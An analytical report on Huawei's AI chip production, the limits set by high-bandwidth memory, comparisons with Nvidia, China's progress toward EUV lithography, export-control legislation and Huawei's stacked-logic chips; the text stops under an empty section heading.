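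The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip that uses it, so HBM3E from wafers started in December 2026 would be in finished chips around May 2027. If Huawei launches the 960DT in the first quarter, the first units will probably need memory from CXMT's earlier small batches, another supplier or smugglers.

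CXMT makes plenty of ordinary DRAM. It was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of global revenue. But only about 9% of its wafer capacity goes to HBM in 2026, according to forecasts that Epoch AI cites. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, though they considered the conversion inevitable.

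Export controls slow that conversion but don't block it. They restrict the newest Korean machines for bonding HBM layers, but Patel and colleagues say that CXMT can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. It can also buy tools for making the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and it stockpiled equipment in 2024. China's large packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, are building their own capacity to make these connections and stack the layers, so controls aimed at CXMT alone would miss part of the supply chain.

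Huawei says it developed the 950DT's memory, HiZQ 2.0, itself, but a company can design memory without owning a factory. Epoch AI assumes that the HBM comes from CXMT, from a smaller Chinese maker called XMC, or from smugglers. Epoch thinks the 950PR instead uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic to be HBM. Huawei may eventually make memory itself, since Patel and colleagues think it wants to own every stage of production, including packaging.

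Prices also suggest that memory is scarcer than logic. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported sharp increases in September. The Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, has the details:

| Card | Earlier price (yuan) | September 2026 price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 | more than 80,000 |
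| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 | more than 110,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 170,000–210,000, implied by a rise of 20 to 50% | more than 250,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic die, but the 950DT costs about three times as much. Some of the price gap may be a premium for a chip that can train models, but the main physical difference between the two is their memory. At roughly $35,000, the 950DT costs about 75% more than Epoch AI assumed when it compared the value of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

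Beijing's requests support the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

### What the foreign stockpiles paid for

The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. In between, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total from all suppliers, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs with eight stacks each.

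Epoch AI estimates how much of that memory remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that Huawei obtained 80% of the stacks, and that 80% of its packages work. It also assumes that Huawei made 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each in late 2024 and 2025:

Memory obtained: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB

Memory used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) / 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

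Memory left: about 45 million GB, or enough for 280,000 910Cs

Memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which brings the estimate to the 430,000 in the table. Small changes in the assumptions can change this estimate a lot because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had obtained 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the stockpile would support 130,000 fewer chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

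Huawei also had a stockpile of TSMC's logic dies, which Patel and colleagues put at more than 2.9 million. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies in total, but making them would have taken 2.5 to 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. TSMC could therefore have made the logic dies for all of these chips. SMIC probably made some of them, but the totals don't prove it.

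IFP made a similar point in October 2025. It warned that forecasts of Chinese production were mostly based on models of factory capacity. Given the teardowns, it concluded that China might not yet have made Ascend chips in volume.

The 950 is a better test, because Huawei cannot build it from dies that TSMC made for the 910B. Making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 2.7 million dies if 80% of packages work. At the higher defect density, a wafer has about 50 defect-free dies of the 950's size, so SMIC would need to process about 4,500 wafers a month. That is 7 or 8% of the monthly capacity of 60,000 wafers that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. A count of a million or more 950s on sale would therefore be believable and would be good evidence that SMIC's logic production is no longer the main limit.

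### Why the forecasts disagree

Estimates of Huawei's production for the same year differ by a factor of four or more. The table converts the 2026 estimates to H100-equivalents.

| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | not given | not given | official statement, June 2025 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 630,000 | high end of public projections |
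| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 1.26 million | double the median case |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 | Chinese HBM only in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | all sources of memory |

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for 2025 now looks much too low if it was meant to cover every Ascend chip. Patel and colleagues called it "significantly off the mark", and Epoch AI's later estimate is four times as high. But Epoch takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, so the two sources are not fully independent. The department might have meant only chips with Chinese-made logic, which would make its figure more plausible.

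McGuire used 400,000 as his median for 2025 and called 800,000 "very aggressive", but the later estimates match his high case. He may also have used the wrong year for SemiAnalysis's forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, since the firm's September 2025 report gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026.

The 2026 estimates from Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI differ mostly because they count different chips. Patel and colleagues assumed that foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and that slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, so they counted only chips using CXMT's output of about 2 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates almost the same number of chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, but adds 750,000 950PRs and 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Huawei found a use for slower memory by designing the 950PR to read prompts, which Patel and colleagues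 had not expected.

The estimates of how many chips will use Chinese HBM are similar, but they imply different amounts of memory. A 910C takes eight stacks and a 950DT only four, so Epoch AI's 240,000 chips imply far fewer working stacks than Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026 but treats it as the rate at the end of the year. That assumption and the five-month delay together cut Epoch's estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Reuters' report of low yields and limited production supports the lower estimate, although it concerns HBM3E and CXMT may be making more of the older HBM3.

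McGuire took the high end of published projections for 2025 and assumed that production would grow quickly, with equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026. He did not model memory, the most important constraint, but Epoch AI's estimate falls between his two cases, so his assumptions were reasonable overall.

IFP compared five estimates by converting them to equivalents of Nvidia's B300. In H100-equivalents, the estimates for 2025 range from about 150,000 to 550,000. The low end corresponds to the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips, and the high end to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 3.4% of the 26.1 million that IFP forecast for American companies. That is well above the 1 to 2% that IFP expected from Huawei.

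The forecasts made in 2025 therefore often underestimated Huawei's production, in some cases by a factor of two or more. But the more pessimistic ones were right that HBM would limit production in 2026, and all of them still put Huawei's output at a few percent of Nvidia's. There is still no audited count of the chips Huawei made in either year.

### H200-class chips from 2027

The H200-class chip in these forecasts is Huawei's Ascend 960. Epoch AI estimates how many Huawei could make using only memory produced in China. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, and that Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make just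 under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI expects the 960 to be Huawei's main chip in 2028. Each 960 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so Huawei would make roughly a million chips with the H200's processing power. Epoch's forecast for memory bandwidth also implies about a million chips, because it puts Huawei's output at 2.8 million H100-equivalents of bandwidth and a 960 has about 2.9 times the bandwidth of an H100.

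The number for 2027 should be much smaller. The Chinese HBM in 2026's 240,000 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs, because each 960DT uses three times as much. CXMT's output should grow during 2027, but much of the memory from wafers started in the second half of the year will not be in finished chips until 2028. A total in the low hundreds of thousands seems more likely than a million, unless Huawei obtains a lot of foreign memory.

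Launching the 960DT earlier does not help much here. While memory is scarce, switching from the 96 GB 950DT to the 960DT lowers Huawei's total computing power by a third, because the 960DT does twice as much arithmetic but needs three times the memory. Huawei may therefore keep making many 950s after it has a better chip.

Huawei could also sell a 960DT with half the memory stacks. It would have 144 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, almost the same as an H200. The memory for a million full 960DTs would support two million of these H200-class chips, and making their logic would still use only about a fifth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. Huawei has not announced such a version, but it already sells the 950DT in two memory sizes.

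CXMT's slow HBM3E need not stop Huawei's 960DT from matching the H200's specifications. If the 960DT has eight memory stacks, each must supply 1.2 TB/s to reach the advertised bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s. If each supplied only 0.8 TB/s, as in the H200, the total would still be 6.4 TB/s, a third more than the H200 has. Low yields are a bigger threat because they reduce the number of chips Huawei can finish.

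Production could grow much faster after 2028. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could plausibly devote ten times as many wafers to HBM by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. In a more optimistic scenario, China as a whole processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

For this calculation, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with four times the H200's processing power and 384 GB of memory. The total therefore corresponds to between 3 and 4.5 million chips that most people would probably call dramatically better than an H200. Epoch describes the calculation as far rougher than its other estimates, and the 980 has no published specifications. But if Huawei made even a tenth of the low estimate, about 300,000 chips, it would disprove the pessimistic reading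 of McGuire's ten-year estimate five years before his decade ends.

### Meeting demand and matching Nvidia

Volume parity could mean that China makes as many H200-class chips as its own developers want, or that it produces as much computing power as Nvidia. China could meet the first standard and still fall far short of the second, because Nvidia sells to most of the world.

Market share is a poor measure of whether supply meets demand. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Eric Xu's claim that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* covers a forecast that Chinese designers will take nearly the whole market. But because the US and Chinese governments have largely shut out Nvidia, Chinese firms could have 100% of sales and still make too few chips to meet demand.

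Their customers do seem to be waiting. Huawei has said that it cannot meet Chinese demand, and its prices have risen. 华尔街见闻 reports that ByteDance doubled an order from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, to 100,000 chips, and that Iluvatar gave ByteDance chips it had meant to use itself. Memory is tight for Huawei's competitors too. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) notes that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. A brokerage quoted by 华尔街见闻 says Cambricon's new chip, the 690, has 196 GB of HBM3 and can perform more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That would give it twice as much memory as the smaller 950DT and about 70% of the H200's processing power, which is more than the 950 has.

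Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents fall well short of demand in 2026 if demand is measured by McGuire's figure of three million H200s. If other Chinese designers add half as much again, the ratio that the bank Bernstein estimated for 2025, China makes about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is still less than half of McGuire's figure. Parity in actual use would be further off, because an Ascend chip usually delivers a smaller share of its peak performance than an Nvidia chip does.

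Whether China can meet its own demand by 2030 depends on how fast that demand grows. If demand starts at three million H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei's optimistic-case output of 12 to 18 million would cover it only if demand grew by less than about 41 to 57% a year. Other Chinese designers would add to the supply. But McGuire notes that the computing power used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Total demand may grow more slowly, since developers train few models that large, but 50% a year would be slow compared with the industry's recent growth.

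Matching Nvidia is much harder, and the reason changes over time. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two parts:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB | 2.7 times | about 9 times |
| Combined gap | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory supply grows quickly from a very low base, so the first advantage shrinks. Meanwhile, Nvidia moves to chips that do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI's median assumption for 2028 is that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has 256 GB of memory, less than Huawei's 960DT, but more than nine times the 960DT's FP4 speed. By then, weaker chips would contribute almost as much to Huawei's gap with Nvidia as scarce memory would. This shift matters little for making H200-class chips, because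 the H200's performance is fixed and the number China could make would still depend mainly on memory.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because nobody knows Rubin Ultra's final specifications. Epoch AI thinks the chip could be anywhere from as fast as Rubin to twice as fast. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, in every year through 2028 Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM. Huawei has a larger share when output is measured by memory bandwidth, at 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

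Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, it would make only about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Output in the optimistic case for 2030 is only slightly higher, at 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

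## What the history of lithography says about a decade

A memory shortage may limit how many H200-class chips China makes in the next few years, but the best argument for McGuire's ten-year estimate is about lithography. SMIC can probably match the density of the H200's process with the DUV machines it already has, but each denser process after that needs even more exposures. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an estimate from ASML that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the world's commercial EUV machines and has never sold one to a customer in China.

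McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that chipmaking tools are uniquely hard for China to make itself, less than three weeks before he gave his two estimates. Sohail (2026), in *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise*, reports that the chief executive of Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's mirrors, doubts that multipatterning with low yields is viable in the long run. If they are right, Chinese factories could be stuck near 5 nm until China has its own EUV machines. Huawei could still try to beat the H200 by a wide margin with more silicon or stacked logic. Kuo (2026), in *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*, reports that Zeiss accepts that advanced packaging improves chips but says it cannot fully replace EUV.

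### How an EUV machine works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the wavelength of SMIC's DUV light, and is much harder to produce and direct. The machine works in five steps:

1. A generator releases 50,000 drops of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres wide, into a vacuum chamber.
2. A laser hits each drop twice. The first pulse flattens the drop, and the second turns it into a plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light.
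3. Mirrors collect the light and send it to the mask, which is itself a patterned mirror. Lenses would not work because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the whole path has to be in a vacuum.
4. More mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer.
5. A moving stage carries the wafer under the light in time with the mask. It has to line up each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres.

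Even a good EUV mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The light source therefore has to be very powerful. ASML needed 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), the company's own history of the project.

ASML itself makes only about 15% of an EUV machine and relies on some 5,000 suppliers. Two German companies, Zeiss and TRUMPF, make the mirrors and the laser, and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source. A factory also needs EUV masks, light-sensitive coatings and inspection machines, which come mostly from Japanese and American companies. China has to find replacements for nearly all of these.

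### The Shenzhen prototype

About a week after McGuire's briefing, Reuters reported in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) that a Chinese team had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. It could generate EUV light, and engineers were testing it, but it had not yet made a working chip. This account comes mainly from two unnamed people who knew about the project.

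Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering their old employer's machines. Many had recently retired, and some worked under false names. The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles components from EUV and DUV machines. The project got parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, and used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

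The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun fed EUV light into the optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need a lot of work. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

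As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report that the prototype has made a working chip. In July, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* still described the prototype as years from production. According to 快科技's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), ASML responded to American suspicions that it had illegally shipped EUV machines to China by listing 314 in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China. If the list is right, the Shenzhen team has probably had to work from parts and experience, without a complete machine to copy.

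The clearest new evidence is an EUV light source that the startup Langdao Silex exhibited in Shanghai in October 2026. The company says 90% of the source's components are Chinese, as Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) gives the company's specifications as more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. Staff at the exhibition said mass production was three to five years away.

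If throughput rises in proportion to power, 15 watts is enough for seven or eight wafers an hour. ASML's first test machines, in 2006, had about 2 watts, according to WikiChip. Langdao is past that point but far from a production machine. It would need a laser of about 17,000 watts to reach 250 watts of EUV light at its present efficiency. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that Langdao is developing a more powerful model. The power of the Shenzhen machine's own light source is not public.

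### ASML's timetable

ASML took nine to eighteen years to get from a prototype to commercial products, depending on which machine counts as the prototype. Reuters dates the first working prototype to 2001, but according to Hofman, ASML only assigned a small group to start building one that year. DSPE (2006), a Dutch engineering society, reported that the resulting machine produced its first high-quality images in January 2006. That August, ASML (2006) announced that it had shipped two test machines, one to a research centre in Belgium and one to New York State.

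The New York centre made the first full-size test chips in 2008. In 2010, ASML shipped Samsung a pre-production machine, which ASML elsewhere calls its first prototype. It shipped its first production model in 2013. The first products containing EUV-made chips, two Samsung phones, came out in 2019. The table applies these intervals to a Chinese prototype completed in 2025.

| ASML machine that the Chinese prototype matches | Chinese test chips | First Chinese production machine | First commercial products |
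|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 project, by Reuters' date | 2032 | 2037 | 2043 |
| 2006 test machines | 2027 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 2010 pre-production machine | already due | 2028 | 2034 |

ASML's 2006 machines are probably the closest match to the Chinese prototype, because they also worked but had not yet made chips. The comparison may still make the prototype look more advanced than it is, since ASML's machines had already printed good images. ASML took thirteen years to get from those machines to the first commercial products. At that pace, China would reach the same point in 2038, more than two years after McGuire's decade ends. To finish in time, it would need to take a little under eleven years.

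By this comparison, China's official target is plausible. It allows three years to get from a prototype to working chips, and ASML took two. But ASML then needed eleven more years to get from those test chips to commercial products. At that pace, China would have its first commercial products in 2039 if it made working chips in 2028, and in 2041 if it made them in 2030.

The light source caused much of ASML's delay. ASML planned a machine for 2012 that could process 125 wafers an hour (Stoeldraijer, 2009). That speed needed a 250-watt source, which ASML did not have in regular use until several years later. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, predicted volume production in 2006 and later joked that he was 13 years out. Forecasts of 2028 or 2030 for China deserve some scepticism, given how wrong the people who knew the technology best were.

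Only ASML succeeded with EUV. Canon gave up on it in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, although both had made lithography machines for decades. A forecast based only on ASML's history leaves out the chance that China's project fails or takes much longer than ASML's did.

### Why China could be faster or slower

ASML and its partners spent years unsure whether EUV would work. VerWey recounts that in 1997 an American industry task force ranked it fourth among the candidates for the next kind of lithography, and that in 2005 a keynote speaker predicted nobody would ever use it profitably. Engineers also kept getting more out of DUV, which made EUV less urgent. China's engineers already know which wavelength and which kind of light source work. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the Chinese project was technically feasible and that the only question was how long it would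 take.

China can also spend money without expecting a profit. Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* suggests that state subsidies could make up for an inefficient first machine, but calls the supply chain the fundamental obstacle. Former ASML engineers may know exactly how a Zeiss mirror should perform without knowing how to make one. Used parts can help them build a prototype, but there are too few for dozens of machines and years of repairs.

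In 2012 ASML's customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC also agreed to put a total of $6 billion into the company in return for shares and further EUV development. Hofman writes that chipmakers then needed one or two process generations to learn how to use the machines. China has fewer advanced factories to learn in, and SMIC has no experience producing chips with EUV.

### How good a Chinese machine would need to be

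A machine that generates EUV light may still be unable to print a circuit. One working chip shows that the optics and alignment are good enough at least some of the time. For volume production, the machine must repeat that result for months without many breakdowns or defects. JP Morgan's analysts made the same distinction about China's new DUV machines in July 2026, writing that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

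Chinese AI chips would not need production on TSMC's scale, though. Suppose that each wafer takes 14 EUV exposures and the machine runs 75% of the time. At 125 exposures an hour and 730 hours in a month, it could handle

125 × 730 × 0.75 / 14 ≈ 4,900 wafers a month

Making a million H200-class chips a year would take about 8,000 wafers a month on SMIC's current process. Two machines as fast as ASML's could do the EUV exposures for these wafers. With a 15-watt source, each machine could handle only about 290 wafers a month, so China would need 27 or 28. If each cost around $250 million, the price Reuters gives for ASML's machines, the total would be about $7 billion. Beijing could probably afford that if the machines were reliable.

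Slow machines were a serious problem for ASML because its customers had to make a profit. If China can tolerate slow machines, a better comparison may be with ASML's first production model, from 2013, and the table then gives 2032 for a Chinese equivalent. But state subsidies can't make a chip work if its layers don't line up, and a new machine may run much less than 75% of the time.

AI chips may also take longer than phone chips. The first phones with EUV-made chips came out in 2019, and Nvidia's first data-centre chip made with EUV, the H100, followed in 2022. A similar delay after 2032 would take China to 2035, the last year of McGuire's decade. China could therefore have some EUV-made AI chips by then, but to make large numbers it would have to move considerably faster than ASML did.

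### Forecasts for Chinese EUV

Most industry forecasts are longer than a decade, but they do not all measure the same thing. Fortune (2024) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China about a decade behind the United States in chip technology. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026) reports that he now puts China 10 to 15 years behind the world's best because it lacks EUV.

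Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, said a forecast that China would need 15 years to develop an EUV machine was reasonable, but that China's progress was hard to measure (권, 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*). Experts in South Korea doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

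| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouquet, ASML | July 2024 | about 10 years behind | Chinese chip technology |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | 2030 | working chips |
| Rohmund, Zeiss | September 2026 | 15 years is reasonable | a Chinese EUV machine |
| Experts in South Korea | October 2026 | probably more than 10 years | a viable EUV machine |
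| Langdao's staff | October 2026 | 3 to 5 years | mass production of a light source |
| Fouquet, ASML | November 2026 | 10 to 15 years behind | advanced chip technology |

Fouquet's figure is China's gap with the leading factories, which keep improving, not the time China needs to beat the H200. ASML's newest EUV machines can print features of 8 nm, compared with 13 nm for the standard ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. China does not need to match those machines to beat the H200, which dates from 2024.

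Fouquet's figure is also too long if it refers to transistor density, because SMIC's N+3 reached phones about five years after TSMC introduced a process of similar density. The figure fits the lithography machines better, since Fouquet said the DUV models ASML sells to China are based on technology from 2015.

Most of these forecasters have something to gain. Fouquet and Rohmund know the technology well, but their companies benefit if Washington believes that China is far behind and that tighter controls would backfire. Chinese developers have reasons to sound optimistic. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results, and that announcing a prototype can attract more money. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said China had claimed a domestic DUV machine years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using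 it in mass production.

### Controls on DUV and the MATCH Act

EUV sales are already blocked, so the current dispute is about DUV. SMIC would need DUV machines even in an EUV factory, because chipmakers use EUV only for the finest layers. A ban on new machines would limit how fast SMIC and the memory maker CXMT could expand, and a ban on parts and servicing could gradually reduce output from their existing machines.

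In his testimony, McGuire complained that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched American rules for advanced Chinese factories. He wanted countrywide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would do much of what he wanted. According to The Economist, it would block DUV sales to China and restrict servicing, spare parts and software for the hundreds of machines already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar controls. If they refused, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines made with American technology.

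The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026). The Dutch government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 8 December 2026. That day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes a softened version of the act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. McGuire told them that the new version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

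Also on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the measure was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to lobby against it. A postponement is less likely because the act is in the House text, but Congress could still change or remove it.

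### Could tighter controls help Chinese toolmakers?

Fouquet argues that a complete DUV ban would make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. ASML has had close to 100% of China's lithography market for almost 30 years, so a Chinese toolmaker has had few chances to sell a machine and learn from its faults. Rohmund also thinks further controls would only speed up Chinese innovation.

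China's DUV industry is already growing. Potkin reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has started making immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its most advanced chips. It reportedly plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and its first customers should include SMIC and CXMT. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's.

Even poor machines could be useful if they worked reliably. If 25 Chinese machines each exposed 55 layers an hour, at most a third of an ASML machine's speed, and ran 75% of the time, they could process about 12,500 wafers a month with 60 layers each. That is more than enough for a million H200-class chips a year, although SMIC's newest process probably has more layers and needs very accurate alignment.

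The history of the Shenzhen project partly supports the argument. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, and China started its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. But Reuters' sources also said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

Beijing already treats EUV as a national priority, so tighter DUV controls would probably not make it try much harder. But the controls would give Aishengna customers, because SMIC has little reason to risk its wafers on an inferior machine while it can buy ASML's. A strict ban would therefore probably reduce China's chip production for several years and improve its DUV machines over a longer period. The improvement could matter by 2035 but would come too late to affect whether Huawei matches the H200 in 2027.

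## What Huawei's work on stacked logic shows

Huawei's main plan for getting past SMIC's density limit without EUV is to split a circuit across two layers of silicon and bond them together, a method it calls LogicFolding. The first mass-produced LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in a folding phone in September 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, so for now the phone chip is the best evidence of what stacking could do for AI chips.

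### How LogicFolding works

On an ordinary chip, all the transistors lie in one layer, and signals travel between them through metal wires. Longer wires delay signals more and take more energy to charge. The slowest path limits the chip's clock speed. LogicFolding moves part of the circuit to a second layer, so a signal that would have travelled hundreds of micrometres sideways can instead go a few micrometres up or down. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), by Tingbo He, the head of Huawei's chip business, reports that folding one processor core shortened its wires by about 30% and removed more than half of its clock buffers, the small amplifiers that carry the clock signal along long wires.

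The two layers need a huge number of connections. The solder bumps that join the layers of an HBM stack are too large and too far apart, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) describes the process:

1. Polish two wafers flat, with copper pads set in a surface of insulating oxide.
2. Align the wafers face to face and press them together.
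3. Heat them slowly. The oxide surfaces bond, and the copper pads expand and fuse.

The pads in the Kirin 9050 Pro are 1.5 micrometres apart. At that spacing, about 54 million fit on a 121 mm² die, which agrees with Huawei's count of more than 50 million. Only 10 to 15% of them carry signals. Some of the most advanced commercial logic chips have connections about 10 micrometres apart, so they fit about a fortieth as many in the same area. Huawei says its 2027 phone chip, which it already has in the laboratory, has a spacing of 1 micrometre.

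### Results from the first phone chip

Huawei compares the new chip with the Kirin 9030 Pro, its single-layer phone chip from 2025. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre, 41% less power in the fastest processor core and a 13% higher peak clock speed.

The last two gains are alternatives. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the power saving with the new core at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. At those settings, Huawei says, the two perform equally well. The higher peak speed, 3.1 GHz, requires the full 1.1 volts. Since power is roughly proportional to clock speed times the square of voltage, the lower settings alone would reduce it to

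(2.5 / 2.75) × (0.9 / 1.1)² ≈ 0.61

of its former level, a saving of 39%. Almost all of the 41% therefore comes from running the core more slowly at a lower voltage. Folding still deserves much of the credit, because signals with less distance to travel can arrive on time at a lower voltage.

Some of Huawei's launch claims use an easier comparison. TrendForce notes that the advertised 42% gain in overall performance is relative to a phone with the older Kirin 9020.

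Independent tests support a substantial gain. The Chinese reviewer Geekerwan found that the processor used over 30% less power than the 9030 Pro at the same clock speed, according to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). It scored 14% higher on a single-core test and 20% higher using all cores, but its single-core score was only 53% of the Apple A19 Pro's. The chip ran at a reduced clock speed because the test software was not adapted to Huawei's operating system, so its true performance may be 10 to 15% better than its scores.

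### What is on the two layers

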